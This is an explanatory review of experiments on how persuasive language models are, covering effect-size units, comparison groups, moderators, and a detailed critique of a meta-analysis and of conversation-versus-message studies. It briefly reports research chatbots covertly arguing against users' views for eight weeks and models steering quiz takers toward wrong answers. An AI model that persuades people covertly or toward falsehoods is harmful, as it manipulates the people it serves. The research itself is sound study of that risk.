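# How subject matter, conversation and personalisation change the persuasive effect of language models, and what single-exposure studies can miss

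## What a persuasion experiment measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluently on almost any subject and argue for a position in conversation. Since the early 2020s, researchers have run experiments to find out whether these arguments change people's minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research, defines persuasion as any intentional attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. The experiments it cites cover politics, public health, shopping, misinformation and charity.

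The results seem to conflict. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies and found language models about as persuasive as people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found models much more persuasive than champion debaters. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views for eight weeks, and found almost no effect. Shortly before Kalla's paper appeared, Tadepalli (2026) asked in a forum post, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, why studies found such strong effects when there was so little sign of AI persuasion in real politics.

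A persuasive effect is a difference between two groups of people. Some of this conflict arises because these researchers compared different groups, in different units, after different kinds of exposure.

### A typical experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used a common design. Participants first rate a policy statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Software then randomly assigns each participant to a persuader or a comparison group. Those assigned to a persuader exchange text messages for two to ten turns, typically for about 14 minutes. The comparison group also chats with a model, but about a neutral, non-political topic. Both groups then rate the statement again. To test a static message, researchers replace only the conversation, giving participants a fixed text they cannot reply to.

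Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so any later difference between them comes from the persuasion attempt or from chance. The first rating makes the estimate more precise because the analysis can adjust for where each person started, and people's views differ from one another far more than any conversation changes them.

The comparison group measures change that would have happened anyway. People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and some try to guess what the researcher hopes to see. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, had no such group. They asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no policy questions before and after either a Telegram conversation or a set of short texts. The persuader was either GPT-4 or another person. Participants changed between 18 and 24 percent of their answers,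 but because all of them met a persuader, we can't tell how many answers would have changed without one. They did reportedly tend to switch after meeting disagreement and keep their answers after meeting agreement, which suggests that at least part of the change was persuasion.

For the second measurement, researchers sometimes record factual beliefs, intentions, or acts such as donations instead of opinions. Some ask only how persuasive a message seems, which is a weaker test because a reader can admire an argument without changing their mind.

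### Points, standard deviations and odds

Suppose 1,000 people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre". A researcher assigns 500 of them to a conversation with a model that argues for the charge and 500 to a chat about gardening. Both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards the first group averages 60 and the gardening group 52. The first group moved 10 points, but the gardening group moved 2 without anyone trying to persuade it, so the persuasive effect is 60 − 52 = 8 percentage points (pp). An average effect of 8 could mean that the conversation moved everyone by 8 points, or that it moved one person in five by 40 and the rest not at all.

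Points are of little use when one study has a 0-to-100 scale and another a five-point scale. Cohen's *d* solves this by dividing the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average:

*d* = (average of persuaded group − average of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

If the ratings in the example have a standard deviation of 25 points, *d* = 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32. Hedges' *g* corrects *d* for small samples, which tend to exaggerate it, by multiplying it by 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9), where *N* is the total number of people. The correction is negligible with 1,000 people, but with 20 it would lower 0.32 to about 0.31. Hölbling and colleagues needed a common unit because their seven studies used five-point scales, a 101-point scale and a count of who complied. None reported a standardised effect, so the team calculated *d*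 from the published averages and test statistics and converted it to *g*.

The price of the common unit is that it depends on who is in the sample. Had the 1,000 people disagreed less to begin with, with a standard deviation of 16, the same 8 points would give *d* = 0.5. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, gives results in both units: a fall of 11.62 points is a *d* of 0.57, and a fall of 9.10 points is 0.46. The spread of answers there was therefore about 20 points. (These are falls from before to after in the same people, not gaps from a comparison group, so they may include some change that would have occurred anyway.)

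A percentage point on a yes-or-no question means one person in a hundred, so it isn't directly comparable to a point on a rating scale. Kalla reports that a single, openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points on a yes-or-no policy question. On the rating scale in the invented example, 0.36 standard deviations would be only 9 points. The two figures can differ this much because a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly has a standard deviation of 50 points, twice that of the invented ratings. A shift of 21 points on a yes-or-no question therefore doesn't show that a conversation was more persuasive than one that moved ratings by 13 points.

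Some researchers report yes-or-no outcomes as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, which Noels and colleagues summarise, 24.4 percent of people who read nothing agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 43.5 percent of those who read an article by GPT-3, a model from 2020. That is a difference of 19 percentage points. The odds of agreeing were 0.32 without the article and 0.77 with it, and dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 2.4. The same odds ratio corresponds to a much smaller difference when few people agree to begin with. For example, it would raise agreement from 2 percent to just under 5 percent.

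### Compared with what

The drivers' charge experiment could include two more groups. One would read a static text in favour of the charge and end at 57, and the other would talk to a human persuader and end at 59. The group that talked to the model ended at 60, so the conversation would have three different effects, depending on which group it is compared with.

| Comparison group | Its average afterwards | Effect of the AI conversation |
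|---|---|---|
| Chat about gardening | 52 | +8 pp |
| Static text | 57 | +3 pp |
| Human persuader | 59 | +1 pp |

The 8 points are an absolute effect, measured against no persuasion attempt, while the 3 points and the 1 point are relative effects, measured against another way of persuading. In the study of expert persuaders, debaters moved people 8.3 percentage points more than the neutral chat did, and models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did, so the models' absolute effect was about 13 points. In Goldstein's experiment, the sign of the effect depends on the comparison. Agreement among people who read the GPT-3 article was 19 points higher than among those who read nothing, but 4 points lower than among those who read human-written propaganda, 47.4 percent of whom agreed.

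A relative effect near zero is especially easy to misread, since two persuaders can tie because both succeed or because both fail. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) shows how to tell these apart. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, after talking it over with ChatGPT, with another participant or with nobody. Neither adviser changed what people gave. Without the group that talked to nobody, the same data would have read as a machine matching a human adviser. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because only the people with an adviser stated a preference before making the final decision.)

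Hölbling and colleagues report an average *g* of 0.02, which is a purely relative effect because all twelve of their estimates compare a model with a person. It does not show how much either one persuaded people. Kalla's eight-week result is close to an absolute effect, since the comparison group used the same kind of chatbot without the hidden arguments. The two findings measure different things and could both be true of the same model.

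A condition can also raise the absolute effect without changing the relative one. Suppose a model's static text moves people 5 points and a human's moves them 4, while in conversation the model moves them 9 points and the human 8. The model leads by one point in both formats. A researcher who looked only at this lead would conclude that format makes no difference, even though conversation nearly doubles the model's effect. That increase would matter to a campaign choosing between a leaflet and a chatbot.

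### Moderators, mechanisms and interactions

Format, in that example, is a moderator, a condition that changes the size of an effect. Subject matter and personalisation (using information about the recipient to shape what the model writes) are also moderators. Researchers can assign some moderators at random, as they do with format, but can only observe others, and an observed moderator may merely be correlated with whatever changes the effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested 14 characteristics of their participants and found that two clearly altered the models' lead over human persuaders. One was prior attitude. The lead was 8.7 pp among people who began fairly opposed to the statement (the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 pp among people who began fairly favourable (the 75th). They point out that the reason may be partly arithmetical, because someone who already agrees has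 less room to move up the scale.

A mechanism is the process that produces the effect. One candidate is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Models in the same study made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human message length and typing speed, they made about 12, and their lead over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. This is consistent with claim density as the mechanism, though the restriction changed length, speed and claims together. *Just the Facts* removed the facts more directly by instructing a model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Of the several altered versions of the conversation in that study, only this one clearly weakened the effect. Shorter replies did not, and neither did telling participants in advance that the model would try to persuade them.

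Identifying a moderator takes different evidence from identifying a mechanism, and the distinction matters in practice. If conversation beats a static message because it delivers more claims, a longer leaflet should be equally persuasive, but no leaflet will be if the advantage comes from answering the reader's own objections.

Two moderators interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The invented figures below are absolute effects in percentage points.

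| | Static message | Conversation | Gain from conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Politics | 5 | 11 | +6 |

Conversation adds 2 points in health and 6 in politics, so the interaction is 6 − 2 = 4 points. If conversation had also added 2 points in politics, the cell for politics with conversation would be 7 and there would be no interaction. Here the effect of conversation depends on the subject, and an average over both subjects would not describe the effect in either one.

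Experiments have produced both patterns. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of making a model more persuasive, separately and together. One was to train it on earlier dialogues that had worked, and the other was to have a second model score several possible replies and send the one with the highest predicted effect. Scoring replies added 2.32 pp, training on dialogues added almost nothing, and the interaction was not significant. Noels and colleagues describe a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues that appears to show an interaction, since personal information about the opponent helped GPT-4 but did not help human debaters.

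Small studies can rarely show whether two moderators interact. With four equal groups, the margin of error on an interaction is twice that on the average effect of either moderator, so detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes four times as many people. Havin and Kleinman had 50 people in each of four groups. Conversation raised the share of changed answers from 18.4 to 19.2 percent when the persuader was GPT-4, and from 21.2 to 23.6 percent when it was a person. These gains differ by 1.6 percentage points, which is far too small a difference to distinguish from chance with 200 people.

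### Format and number of sessions

In most of this research, "interactive" and "multi-turn" describe a conversation of about 15 minutes, not a relationship that builds up over time. Studies can differ both in whether the recipient can reply and in whether the persuader raises the issue on one occasion or several, which gives four kinds of study.

Goldstein's propaganda articles were static messages that people read in one session. The debater study used conversations, but it was also a single-exposure study, because participants could come back for further sessions but discussed a different issue each time within each study. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversation, which tests how long the effect of one exposure lasts, not the effect of repeated exposure.

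Studies with many sessions are scarcer and often measure something other than changes in opinion. Noels and colleagues describe two such studies. Wu and colleagues spent five weeks testing MindShift, a phone app that used a language model to write short prompts discouraging excessive phone use. Kumar and colleagues ran a three-week trial of a chatbot that encouraged mindfulness exercises. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes a month of daily conversations, but it measures whether people come to prefer confiding in an AI. *Tailored to you* (2026), itself a study of personalised models over time, cites a longitudinal trial by Kirk and colleagues that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user and measured wellbeing and attachment.

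| | One session | Many sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Static message | Goldstein's propaganda articles | MindShift's prompts over five weeks |
| Conversation | Debater study by Hackenburg and colleagues; *Just the Facts* | Eight-week field experiment by Kalla; Kumar's three-week mindfulness trial |

Most conversation studies belong in the lower left cell. Hölbling and colleagues note that research on AI persuasion relies mainly on one-off scenarios, and the debater study ends with a call for experiments on repeated conversations. Kalla's experiment partly answers that call, but the eight weeks of covert argument differed from the single open conversation in more than the number of sessions. During the eight weeks, the chatbot hid its purpose and waited for the topic to come up, while in the single conversation it set out to persuade from the start. The difference between 0.034 and 0.36 standard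 deviations therefore does not isolate the effect of repetition.

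## What the pooled comparison of AI and human persuaders shows

A meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in December 2025, pooled the results of seven studies comparing language models with human persuaders. It estimated the average difference between them and looked for reasons why the studies disagreed. On average, language models and humans were nearly equally persuasive, and this finding holds up reasonably well. The findings about format and subject matter are much weaker, because the studies differ in so many ways at once that several other explanations would fit just as well.

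### Seven studies and a near tie

The team searched five databases up to 22 May 2025 for papers whose titles mentioned both persuasion and AI. The search found 112 distinct records, from which seven studies met the team's criteria. Each compared a language model directly with human persuaders, tested the two on separate groups of people, measured some form of persuasion and reported enough statistics to calculate an effect size. The team excluded four more studies because it could not get the missing figures from their authors.

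Three of the seven used conversations. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared Claude chatbots with human-made videos and campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate against GPT-4 or another person. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had Claude or a paid human try to steer people's answers in a quiz. (The meta-analysis cites an earlier version of the quiz paper, with Schoenegger as first author.)

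The other four used static messages. One was Goldstein's propaganda experiment. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues tested policy messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, Karinshak and colleagues tested pro-vaccination messages by GPT-3, and Chu and Liu tested health stories by GPT-4.

Together the studies had 17,422 participants and supplied twelve estimates. The average difference was *g* = 0.02 in favour of the models (95 percent confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). On a rating scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the models lead by half a point, and the interval runs from about 1 point in people's favour to about 2 points in the models' favour.

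This average is fairly stable. In their preprint, Hölbling and colleagues found that it stayed indistinguishable from zero whichever study they left out. Including only peer-reviewed studies raised it to 0.046, which was still not significant. That restriction also removes all three Claude estimates, so the result shows roughly how GPT-3 and GPT-4 alone compared with people. However, Egger's test, which looks for a link between a study's size and its result, was significant (*p* = .018). Such a link can mean that small studies with unremarkable results went unpublished, but a second method estimated that no results were missing. The team suspects that the link comes mainly from one small, unusually favourable estimate, in which GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents.

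The average is hard to interpret because some studies compared models with ordinary survey participants and others with professional campaign advertisements or real propaganda. A model could look more persuasive in one study than in another because the human messages it was compared with were weaker. None of the seven studies used champion debaters, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so the near tie does not contradict the later finding that models beat expert debaters.

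### How much the studies disagree

Even if all twelve comparisons had the same true effect, the estimates would differ somewhat by chance, because each study samples different people. A statistic called *I*² measures how much of the variation is left after allowing for this:

*I*² = variance of the true effects ÷ (variance of the true effects + typical sampling variance)

Hölbling and colleagues report an *I*² of 76 percent, so about three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies (heterogeneity) rather than chance.

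*I*² is a proportion, so it does not show how large the differences are. Very large studies have almost no sampling error, so a set of them could have an *I*² of 90 percent even if their true effects differed by a trivial amount. The sample sizes in the paper imply a typical sampling variance of about 0.0031, which allows a rough estimate of the size of the differences. If sampling error makes up the remaining 24 percent of the variance, the variance of the true effects is about 0.0031 × 0.76 ÷ 0.24 = 0.0098, which is a standard deviation of about 0.10.

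If the true effects are spread around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.10, most of them lie between about −0.2 and +0.2. On the 25-point scale, a new study of the same general kind could plausibly find either people or models ahead by 5 points. This range is more informative than the average for anyone planning a particular use of a model.

### One condition at a time, then all together

To explain the differences, the team used meta-regression, which treats each study as a data point and predicts its effect size from features of the study. They tested three features, first separately and then in one joint regression. They sorted subject matter into health, politics and "other", which covers the quiz and the propaganda.

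| Comparison | Difference in *g*, tested alone | Difference in *g*, tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Static message instead of conversation | −0.048 | −0.494 |
| Politics instead of health | −0.039 | −0.221 |
| Other instead of health | −0.147 | −0.271 |
| GPT-3 or 3.5 instead of GPT-4 | −0.06 | +0.219 |
| Claude instead of GPT-4 | −0.10 | −0.236 |

None of the estimates in the middle column is statistically significant (*p* = .525 for format, .338 for domain and .596 for model), but all of those in the right-hand column are. The joint regression accounted for 82 percent of the variance between studies and reduced *I*² to 36 percent. The estimates measure differences in the models' lead over people, so −0.494 means that models did much worse relative to human persuaders in static messages than in conversation.

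The format coefficient can change tenfold when the features of studies overlap. In this set, every GPT-3 study and every health study used static messages, while every Claude study used conversation. A simple comparison of the two formats therefore also compares different models and subjects, a problem known as confounding.

The joint coefficients show how the overlap works. Counting each estimate equally, the static-message studies had a more favourable mix of subjects, worth +0.129 according to the regression, and a more favourable mix of models, worth +0.298. These advantages nearly cancel the supposed disadvantage of the format:

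−0.494 + 0.129 + 0.298 = −0.067

This is close to the −0.048 that the team found when they tested format alone and gave larger studies more weight. A small raw difference could therefore hide a large effect of format. Whether it does depends on the two corrections, and the correction for models is suspect because it requires GPT-3 to be considerably more persuasive than its successor, GPT-4.

### What the joint regression compares

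The twelve estimates cover only seven combinations of model, format and domain. Adding the published coefficients gives the regression's predicted effect for each combination. Each sum starts from the intercept, 0.442, which is the predicted effect for a GPT-4 conversation about health.

| Study | Model | Format | Domain | Calculation | Predicted *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debates | GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 0.442 − 0.221 | 0.221 |
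| Policy chatbot | Claude | Conversation | Politics | 0.442 − 0.221 − 0.236 | −0.015 |
| Quiz | Claude | Conversation | Other | 0.442 − 0.271 − 0.236 | −0.065 |
| Health stories | GPT-4 | Static | Health | 0.442 − 0.494 | −0.052 |
| Vaccination messages | GPT-3 | Static | Health | 0.442 − 0.494 + 0.219 | 0.167 |
| Policy messages | GPT-3 or 3.5 | Static | Politics | 0.442 − 0.494 − 0.221 + 0.219 | −0.054 |
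| Propaganda | GPT-3 | Static | Other | 0.442 − 0.494 − 0.271 + 0.219 | −0.104 |

None of the seven studies tested a conversation about health with any model, so no row has the combination of conditions that the intercept represents. The highest value in the regression, 0.442, is therefore an extrapolation.

The table also shows that each combination belongs to only one study. A regression that used only the studies' names as predictors would have seven parameters and would account for all the variance between the studies without explaining why they differ. The joint regression has six parameters. Five of the studies contributed two estimates each, but both have the same model, format and domain in the regression, so the second adds no information about any of the three.

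With seven studies and six parameters, the regression can fail to fit the data in only one way. Because the quiz and the propaganda share the label "other", the regression requires the gap between quiz and politics among the Claude studies to equal the gap between propaganda and politics among the GPT-3 studies, and both gaps are −0.050 in the table. Since this is the only testable constraint, an *R*² of 82 percent is weak evidence that format, domain and model are the right explanations. Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn that, with so few studies and so many predictors, the regression may overfit, meaning that it may fit chance features of these particular studies.

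The format coefficient can be traced back to individual studies. GPT-4 is the only model that appears in both formats, so the coefficient has to start from the two GPT-4 studies. The health stories have a predicted effect of −0.052 and the debates 0.221, a difference of −0.273. But one study was about health and the other about politics, so the regression corrects for domain. The correction comes from the GPT-3 studies, where the political messages scored 0.221 lower than the vaccination messages. If health favours models by 0.221, the health stories ought to have beaten the debates by that much, yet they fell short by 0.273. The regression attributes the whole discrepancy to format:

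−0.273 − 0.221 = −0.494

Almost half of the format effect therefore comes from a correction for domain, which is based on a different model in a different format. The correction applies to GPT-4 conversations only if the effect of domain does not depend on format, which these studies cannot show.

The correction may not measure a difference between domains. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports political experiments from late 2022 in which participants rated their support for a policy before and after reading a short message. The vaccination study measured perceived message effectiveness, which is how persuasive people rated a message to be. Lay people wrote the human-written messages in the political experiments, while according to Liu and colleagues, a public health authority wrote those in the vaccination study. The gap of 0.221 could therefore come from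 the subject, the outcome measure or the human writers. If none of it came from the subject, the format coefficient would shrink to −0.273.

The remaining comparison would be between people debating an opponent and other people reading a health story. Half of the debate data came from debates in which the persuader had personal information about the opponent. The team recorded personalisation but left it out of the regression, so the format coefficient includes any benefit from it. The confidence interval on that coefficient, from −0.768 to −0.220, allows for sampling error but not for the possibility that the domain correction is wrong or that personalisation accounts for part of the difference.

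The other coefficients have similar origins. GPT-3's apparent advantage over GPT-4 is the difference between ratings of vaccination messages and the effects of health stories (0.167 − (−0.052) = 0.219). Claude's apparent disadvantage is the difference between the policy chatbot and the debates (−0.015 − 0.221 = −0.236), which could easily be due to how persuasive the human material was. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues chose a three-minute video of a teacher because it had persuaded people strongly in earlier research. The chatbot moved attitudes by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.349, so Claude's relative effect is near zero even though it was clearly persuasive.

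None of the seven studies randomly assigned people to receive a model's argument as either a conversation or a static message. Salvi and colleagues varied the persuader and its access to personal data, but every condition was a debate. The study by Chen and colleagues, which supplied 8,411 of the 17,422 participants, includes both formats, but the chatbot, Claude, always conversed and the human advocates always appeared in a video. The near tie in that study could mean that Claude and the human advocates were equally good persuaders, or that Claude was the weaker persuader and made up the difference through the advantages of conversation.

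Meta-regression is more trustworthy when the studies it compares are alike in other respects. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* used it within a single experiment on 25,982 US adults. Each participant read a message by a human researcher or by one of 24 language models, or read nothing, and then gave an opinion on one of ten policy issues. The regression related each model's persuasive effect to the logarithm of its size. All the models wrote on the same issues, and participants answered the same questions afterwards, so neither the subject nor the outcome measure could produce a false effect of size. (Larger models may still differ from smaller ones in other ways, such as their training.)

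Two more details suggest caution about the joint regression. In the preprint, Hölbling and colleagues describe seven static-message estimates and five conversational ones, but report eight and four when they test the effect of format. The journal version has seven and five in both places, which matches the list of studies, and the coefficients did not change. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, September 2025), pooled eight studies with 20,184 participants, again with twelve estimates. Its average was practically the same, at 0.01, but the heterogeneity remaining after the joint regression was 14 percent, compared with 36 percent in the later version. The near tie was therefore more stable across the two sets of studies than the regression's close fit.

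### The quiz experiment

For the quiz study, the joint regression predicts −0.065, a slight advantage for human persuaders. The study itself found a clear advantage for Claude.

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people online. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, on trivia, common misconceptions ("illusion" questions) and forecasts of future events. Some took it alone, while the others chatted during each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. For every question, the software randomly told the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion.

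The main outcome was compliance, the share of a quiz taker's answers that matched what the persuader argued for. It averaged 67.5 percent with Claude and 59.9 percent with human persuaders, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6). Since the software chose the persuader's side at random, a quiz taker who ignored the persuader would match that side half the time. Relative to this 50 percent baseline, Claude therefore raised compliance by about 17.5 points and human persuaders raised it by about 10.

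Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for correct ones (3.5 points). Compared with people who took the quiz alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised or lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3's compliance rate was 3.2 points higher than that of the first study's human persuaders on the same types of question. This difference was not significant overall, but DeepSeek's lead was significant when it argued for wrong answers.

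Individual compliance rates had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the effect size for Claude against people is 7.6 ÷ 20 = 0.38. Hölbling and colleagues list the outcome as a binary proportion, which would be right if each person had either complied or not. Treating 67.5 and 59.9 percent as shares of people who complied implies a standard deviation of about 48 points and reduces the effect size to between 0.16 and 0.18, depending on the conversion method. Even this smaller figure is positive and well above −0.065.

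Part of the gap could simply result from how the studies were grouped. The quiz and the much larger propaganda study share one coefficient, so the regression pulls their predictions towards a common pattern. The team's separate test of domain suggests that grouping is not the whole explanation. In that test, the two "other" estimates averaged 0.147 below the health estimates. Judging by the predictions in the table, the health estimates averaged about 0.06, so the quiz and the propaganda study averaged about −0.09. The 4-point deficit of GPT-3's articles in Goldstein's experiment also converts to about −0.09, so the quiz must have entered the analysis at a similar value. If it had entered at 0.16 or more, the propaganda result would have to be around −0.25 or lower, almost three times as large as the 4-point deficit implies.

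This reconstruction uses rounded coefficients and approximate weights, so it can't establish what happened, but it suggests that the value for the quiz study was too low and that its sign may have been reversed. Correcting the value would raise the overall average only slightly, from 0.02 to between 0.04 and 0.06, because the quiz study is one of twelve estimates and carries about a twelfth of the weight. The joint regression would be affected more. It fits only if the gap between quiz and politics among the Claude studies equals the gap between propaganda and politics among the GPT-3 studies, and this is the only test of the regression that the seven studies allow. With the quiz at 0.38, the first gap would be about +0.4 and the second would still be slightly negative, so the regression would fail.

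### How large a proper test would have to be

The non-significant results from testing each feature alone do not show that format and subject matter are unimportant. The tests may have had too little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. For an experiment with two equal groups and the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, the required number of people is:

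people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and a researcher wants to detect a persuasive effect of 3 percentage points. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × (25 ÷ 3)², or about 1,090 people per group and 2,200 in total.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's persuasive effect is 3 points larger in politics than in health. Testing this interaction takes four groups, one with the model and one without it in each domain, and the sampling error of all four adds up. Each group therefore needs about 2,180 people, or about 8,700 in total. If the researcher also measures opinions beforehand, and these correlate at 0.8 with the later ratings, adjusting for them removes 64 percent of the variance and reduces the total to about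 3,100.

The meta-analysis includes 17,422 participants, but they were not assigned to a format or domain across studies, so its tests of these moderators depend on twelve estimates from seven studies. The confidence interval for the format difference, tested alone, ran from −0.200 to 0.101. A test with that precision has 80 percent power only for differences of about 0.21 or more, which is 5 points on the 25-point scale, and would probably miss a real difference of 3 points.

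Adding more participants to the same studies would help only a little, because the true effects vary with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Even with unlimited participants, comparing seven static-message estimates with five conversational ones could reliably detect only differences above about 0.16, or 4 points. Detecting a 3-point difference with studies of about the present size would require roughly 14 independent estimates for each format, from studies without the present overlap between format, model and subject.

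A single experiment that assigns format at random can compare formats without pooling studies. It also avoids the confounding, because everyone can answer the same questions about the same issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 people for three experiments on political persuasion and randomly assigned some of them to a static message instead of a conversation.

Before Hölbling's team began, Huang and Wang (2023) had pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* They too found no overall difference between AI and human communicators. AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do, but did not differ significantly from humans in its effect on perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour. Results also varied with the role of the AI and the experimental setting. Huang and Wang could compare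 conditions far better with 121 experiments than Hölbling's team could with seven. But their AI communicators included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, and the paper appeared online in August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Few of the experiments can have involved a large language model that wrote its own arguments, so their result is a poor guide to how format or subject matter affects the persuasiveness of current models.

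## Conversation compared with a single message

Two large studies have randomly assigned people to either a conversation with a language model or a static message written by one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found conversation 40 to 50 percent more persuasive, while *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear difference. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Hackenburg's participants spent longer in conversation, and every form of persuasion had a smaller effect in Argyle's experiments, so a similar proportional gain would have been hard to detect. Neither study shows why conversation helps when it does.

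### The two studies

Hackenburg's team ran three survey experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. They had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part more than once, and the number of individuals was 42,357. Nineteen models argued for 707 political positions on subjects such as housing, immigration and healthcare. As in the debater study, participants rated their agreement before and after the attempt to persuade them. They could leave a conversation after two turns and receive the same fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

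In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o wrote the message for about 1,500 people in one experiment, and GPT-4.5 wrote it for 926 people in the other.

| Model | Effect of the static message | Extra effect of conversation | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 pp | +2.94 pp | 1.45 to 4.43 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 pp | +3.60 pp | 2.55 to 4.65 |

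The team describes these gains as 41 and 52 percent, although 2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1. A month later, conversation's advantage over a single message had almost disappeared for GPT-4o (3.17 points against 3.00), so the table's figures apply only to the immediate effect.

The conversations and static messages differed somewhat in the model's instructions as well as in format, which could have made the conversations more or less persuasive. In the conversations, software randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts. The static messages had no assigned strategy. Across the whole study, models told to present facts moved people 10.6 points, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them 8.3, and some other strategies had smaller effects than either. Personal information about the recipient should not bias the comparison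 in this way, because about half the participants in each format were assigned a model that had it.

Argyle and colleagues ran their two experiments in the United States in May 2024, with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial social and political topics. GPT-4 argued against whatever view each person started with. It used one of four methods:

- a generic static message
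- a static message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly for the opposing position
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling in which the interviewer asks questions that help people talk themselves into a change

The comparison groups read or chatted about board games. The two static messages and the direct conversation had similar effects, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The team had predicted that each method would be more persuasive than the one listed before it. Effects were typically between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, though the interview had no significant effect on immigration.

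GPT-4 had information about the person's background in both kinds of conversation, so the fairest test of format compares the direct conversation with the tailored message rather than the generic one. The choice of message makes little difference here because the two were about equally persuasive.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that Argyle's team gave people the same arguments in every format, while Hackenburg's conversations could add new ones. To check what their messages contained, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise in one sentence the main argument each person saw. They then converted the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and plotted them. The full texts formed separate clusters for each method, but the summaries overlapped, so people apparently saw the same main arguments whether they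 read a message or had a conversation.

This supports only part of the explanation. The check can't show that the formats contained equal amounts of evidence, because a text with two supporting facts and a text with ten can have the same one-sentence summary. Time spent is a better guide to the amount of evidence.

| Study and format | Messages from the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, static | 1, of 200 words | About a minute of reading |
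| Hackenburg, conversation | 9 on average from GPT-4o, 7 from GPT-4.5 | 9 minutes on average across models |
| Argyle, static | 1 | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Argyle, conversation | 6 turns | A few minutes at most |

The number of turns was similar, but Hackenburg's participants spent much longer on each one. Argyle and colleagues say they deliberately kept their conversations short. GPT-4.5's seven messages would match the 200-word text if they averaged only 29 words each, so its conversations almost certainly contained more material. If the messages averaged 100 words, participants would have read 700 words instead of 200.

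A conversation can contain more words than a static message without containing many more facts. Hackenburg's team used GPT-4o to count fact-checkable claims and found 466,769 in about 91,000 conversations, or roughly five per conversation. Across the eight strategies they compared, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, five extra claims would add 1.5 points. That is only about half of conversation's advantage over static messages, even assuming the static messages contained no checkable claims. Explaining the whole advantage would take 10 to 12 extra claims per conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than the average model in the study, but the calculation suggests that something besides the number of facts could have contributed.

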